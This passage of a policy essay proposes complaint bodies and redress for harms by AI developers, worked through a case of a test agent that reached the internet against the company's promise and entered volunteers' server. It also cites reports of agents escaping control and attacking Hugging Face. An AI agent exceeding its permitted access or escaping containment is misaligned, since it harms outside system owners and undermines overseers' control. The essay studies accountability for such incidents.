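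The panel could find that the company broke its promise to keep the agent off the internet, since the exception covered only one site. It would be harder to find a breach over the ignored alert, because the company could argue that its monitoring was "appropriate". The framework has no rule about telling a system's owner that an agent has entered it, so the panel couldn't fault the company for leaving the volunteers to discover the intrusion themselves.

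A published framework can be one standard for judging complaints, but the panel's founding rules should also cover the company's security policies, its public promises to notify victims, and agreements such as the White House accord. The rules should give the panel the final say on what those documents mean in each case it hears.

The panel should apply the versions of companies' promises in force on 2 March, because companies can rewrite them. The Just Security article criticises Anthropic for removing from its framework, in February 2026, a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

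The external body could apply common rules to all its members. One might forbid agents from entering a system without its owner's permission, and another might require a member to tell the owner within 48 hours of learning of an intrusion. The developer would have broken the first rule, and also the second if it learned of the intrusion before the volunteers wrote. The body wouldn't have to decide what "as appropriate" means. Yoshino and Lemos would accept either a company's prior commitments or an outside standard such as human rights law, as long as the company couldn't change the standard whenever it became inconvenient.

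### Opening the records without exposing secrets

*Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* lists collecting evidence to support a claim as a step in seeking redress. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the burden of evidence as a limit on existing remedies. With inspection, the volunteers would no longer have to collect most of the evidence themselves. They would supply their server logs, and the investigators would obtain the rest.

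For this complaint, the investigators need the agent's full activity record, the network logs, the test settings, the approval for internet access, the alert, and staff messages about the incident. They should also be allowed to interview the engineer who dismissed the alert and the person who approved the exception. They don't need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its training data or customers' conversations. Legal advice could stay confidential, but the company couldn't hide facts merely by sending them to a lawyer.

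Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would give directors the full report and the public a redacted one. A complaints body could do the same and also write a version for the complainants.

| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Two investigators | All relevant records, on company premises |
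| The board's safety committee | The full report |
| The volunteers | Everything the agent did on their server, and the draft findings, so that they can comment before the decision |
| The public | The findings and reasons, without details that would help an attacker |

The volunteers need their own version because they know things the company doesn't. For example, they could point out that the agent had also changed a file that doesn't appear in the company's logs. Brundage and colleagues would give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, but their executive summary includes none for people the company has harmed.

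If the company refused to hand over a record, an outside arbitrator would decide within ten days whether it had to. The body would publish the number of refusals and the reason for each. If the company still withheld a record after the arbitrator ordered its release, the investigators could assume that it supported the volunteers' account. Without such a penalty, a company would benefit from withholding damaging records. Each redaction would have a stated reason and an end date, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for developers' decision records. Once the company had closed the route the agent used to reach the internet, the public could read how the agent had done it.

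### When the board rejects the finding

The panel concludes that the company broke its promise and that this caused the outage. It recommends paying the volunteers $9,600 (120 hours at $80), warning the 340 users and closing the agent's route to the internet. If the safety committee doesn't decide within 30 days, the recommendations take effect.

The committee could refuse to pay, but it would have to publish detailed reasons next to the panel's finding. It couldn't declare that there had been no breach, as the International Finance Corporation's board did in the Cambodian case. If it disliked the panel's reading of the framework, it could change the framework, but only for future cases.

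The volunteers might then have a public finding but no money. They could take the finding to a court or an attorney general, and customters might ask the company about it. Development banks' complaint offices can't issue binding orders either, but a handful have prompted banks to halt or suspend projects, according to Accountability Counsel's *Beyond Remedies*. But Bradlow (2026), in *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, recalls a finding against the International Finance Corporation over a coal-fired power plant in India that was ignored.

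The external body could order the payment and the warning, and set a deadline for closing the route, but the company's engineers would decide how to close it. The board couldn't reject the order, though it could ask an arbitrator to correct a serious legal error. The contract between the developers and the body would give complainants the right to enforce it, so the volunteers could go to court if the company still didn't pay.

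The company might leave the scheme instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer facing a very costly decision can withdraw or move its work elsewhere. A company wouldn't leave over $9,600, but it might over an order to stop testing agents for three months. The contract could protect the volunteers by requiring a year's notice and keeping pending cases alive. Enforcing it against a company determined to break it would take at least a long lawsuit.

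An opinion piece in Accounting Today wants Congress to pass a law attaching automatic consequences to violations that independent examiners verify, just as a failed inspection grounds an aircraft. Such a law would make the examiners' findings far more contentious.

Under either body, an investigator should return six months later and test whether an agent can still reach the internet by the same route.

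### Twelve hundred complaints a week

A body that also heard complaints about chatbots would face a much harder problem of scale. If a developer had 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million complained each week, the body would receive 1,200 complaints a week, or about 62,000 a year. By May 2026 the World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints in some three decades, according to Bradlow. The developer's body would receive more than that in a single working day if complaints arrived at an even pace. The estimate may be low, since Meta's Oversight Board received more than 10,000 appeals a week in 2024.

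If a first check took one hour, 30 full-time staff could read all 1,200 complaints. Fully investigating them all, at 200 hours each, would take 6,000 staff. The body could therefore answer everyone but not investigate every case.

The body could investigate a random sample of complaints. If it took 12 of the 1,200 complaints each week, it would need about 60 investigators. If one fault lay behind 5% of complaints, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 46% in a week and about 91% over four weeks. But if only three of the 1,200 concerned a rare and dangerous fault, the weekly chance of including one would be about 3%. Sampling would also leave 99% of complainants without an investigation purely by chance.

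Grouping complaints by their likely cause is fairer to people. If staff could sort 1,200 complaints into 40 groups, they could investigate one or two cases from each and apply the result to the rest. But two people hurt by the same faulty filter may describe it in completely different ways, so staff would need the company's technical records to recognise the shared cause. De Troya and colleagues found that a Dutch city's documents on its welfare software recorded no tracking of error metrics, and that civil society staff couldn't tell whether the error reports sent to the software firm concerned individual cases or were merely technical logs. Staff with records like these would find it almost impossible to group complaints reliably.

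A systemic complaint concerns a pattern and doesn't depend on a particular victim. Britain already has a version for consumer markets. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, designated consumer groups can send a "super-complaint" to the competition authority, which must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. A patients' organisation could similarly show a developer's complaints body 30 examples of dangerous advice about mixing medicines and require it to answer. Systemic complaints could also cover harms such as exclusion from AI services, which, as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, has no single aggrieved person. But this route wouldn't help people whose problems no organisation takes up.

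The best combination is probably to answer every complainant, group similar complaints, and let qualified organisations bring complaints about systemic problems. The body could then use sampling to check its own work. If staff rejected 1,000 complaints in a week, panel members could reread 50 at random. If they found five mistakes, staff had probably rejected about 100 complaints wrongly.

A new body could also start by taking complaints from people whose systems an agent has entered, like the two volunteers. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Even if 80 such incidents each led to a complaint, about nine full-time staff could investigate them all in a year, at 200 hours per complaint.

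### Objections and replies

Critics could fairly expect a developer to end up controlling a complaints body it pays for. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend asking who pays the people doing the checking and who can dismiss them. The body they propose would take no more than 20% of its money from any one contributor, so it would need at least five contributors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all have to join and pay equal shares, unless investors also contributed, as the plan allows.

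A panel inside one company could never meet that test. An irrevocable trust would help, and so would having several members. Bradlow argues that three people can resist pressure better than a single head. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving in either direction between companies and audit firms. Even so, many of the people who can read an agent's logs will have worked for a developer or will want to. Publishing the body's findings could help outsiders notice if it becomes too lenient.

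Delay is a more serious problem in AI than in road building, because the developer may have replaced the model before anyone finishes investigating it. The Just Security article calls a body that only responds to cases after harm has occurred "structurally too slow for AI". But testing practices often outlast a model, and a complaint can warn a company early. If the German wiki's moderators had been able to send their logs to someone required to examine them, OpenAI would have had another chance to see what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face.

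Some complaints would certainly be frivolous, and AI makes complaints easier to write. Horton reports in *The Property Ombudsman's view* that AI is changing the tone, volume and complexity of the disputes reaching her office. The one-hour check limits the time spent on a hopeless complaint, and staff can reject duplicates together. A competitor that complained to learn secrets would see only what the agent had done on the competitor's own systems. A fee would deter some nuisance complaints, but also volunteers who had already lost 120 hours.

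Developers will reasonably worry about leaks, because a report on how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack. Restricting who can read such records reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already accept some risk of leaks when they show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers.

An external body might even encourage companies to share more information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to help organisations share information. They cited NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which was created because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. However, NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and a complaints body that did the same might not tell the two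 volunteers whose agent it was, which they need to know.

The remaining objection is that companies could use a complaints body to replace the law. For example, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over what users do with their systems if the developers accept oversight by private bodies and meet a heightened standard of care. The volunteers could still sue under this proposal, because no user misused the agent. But Jane Doe, whose stalker used ChatGPT to write reports about her, could lose part of her case against OpenAI, and she might have no power to start the oversight offered in exchange.

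A complaints body doesn't need that bargain. Guidance from the CEO Water Mandate says that company grievance mechanisms should not undermine legitimate judicial processes, and the volunteers should be able to use the panel's findings in court. That would make companies more reluctant to join, since a finding could cost them far more than the remedy attached to it. Still, a voluntary scheme can prepare the way for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their clearing house and could suspend or expel members that failed. This work later became a statutory function.
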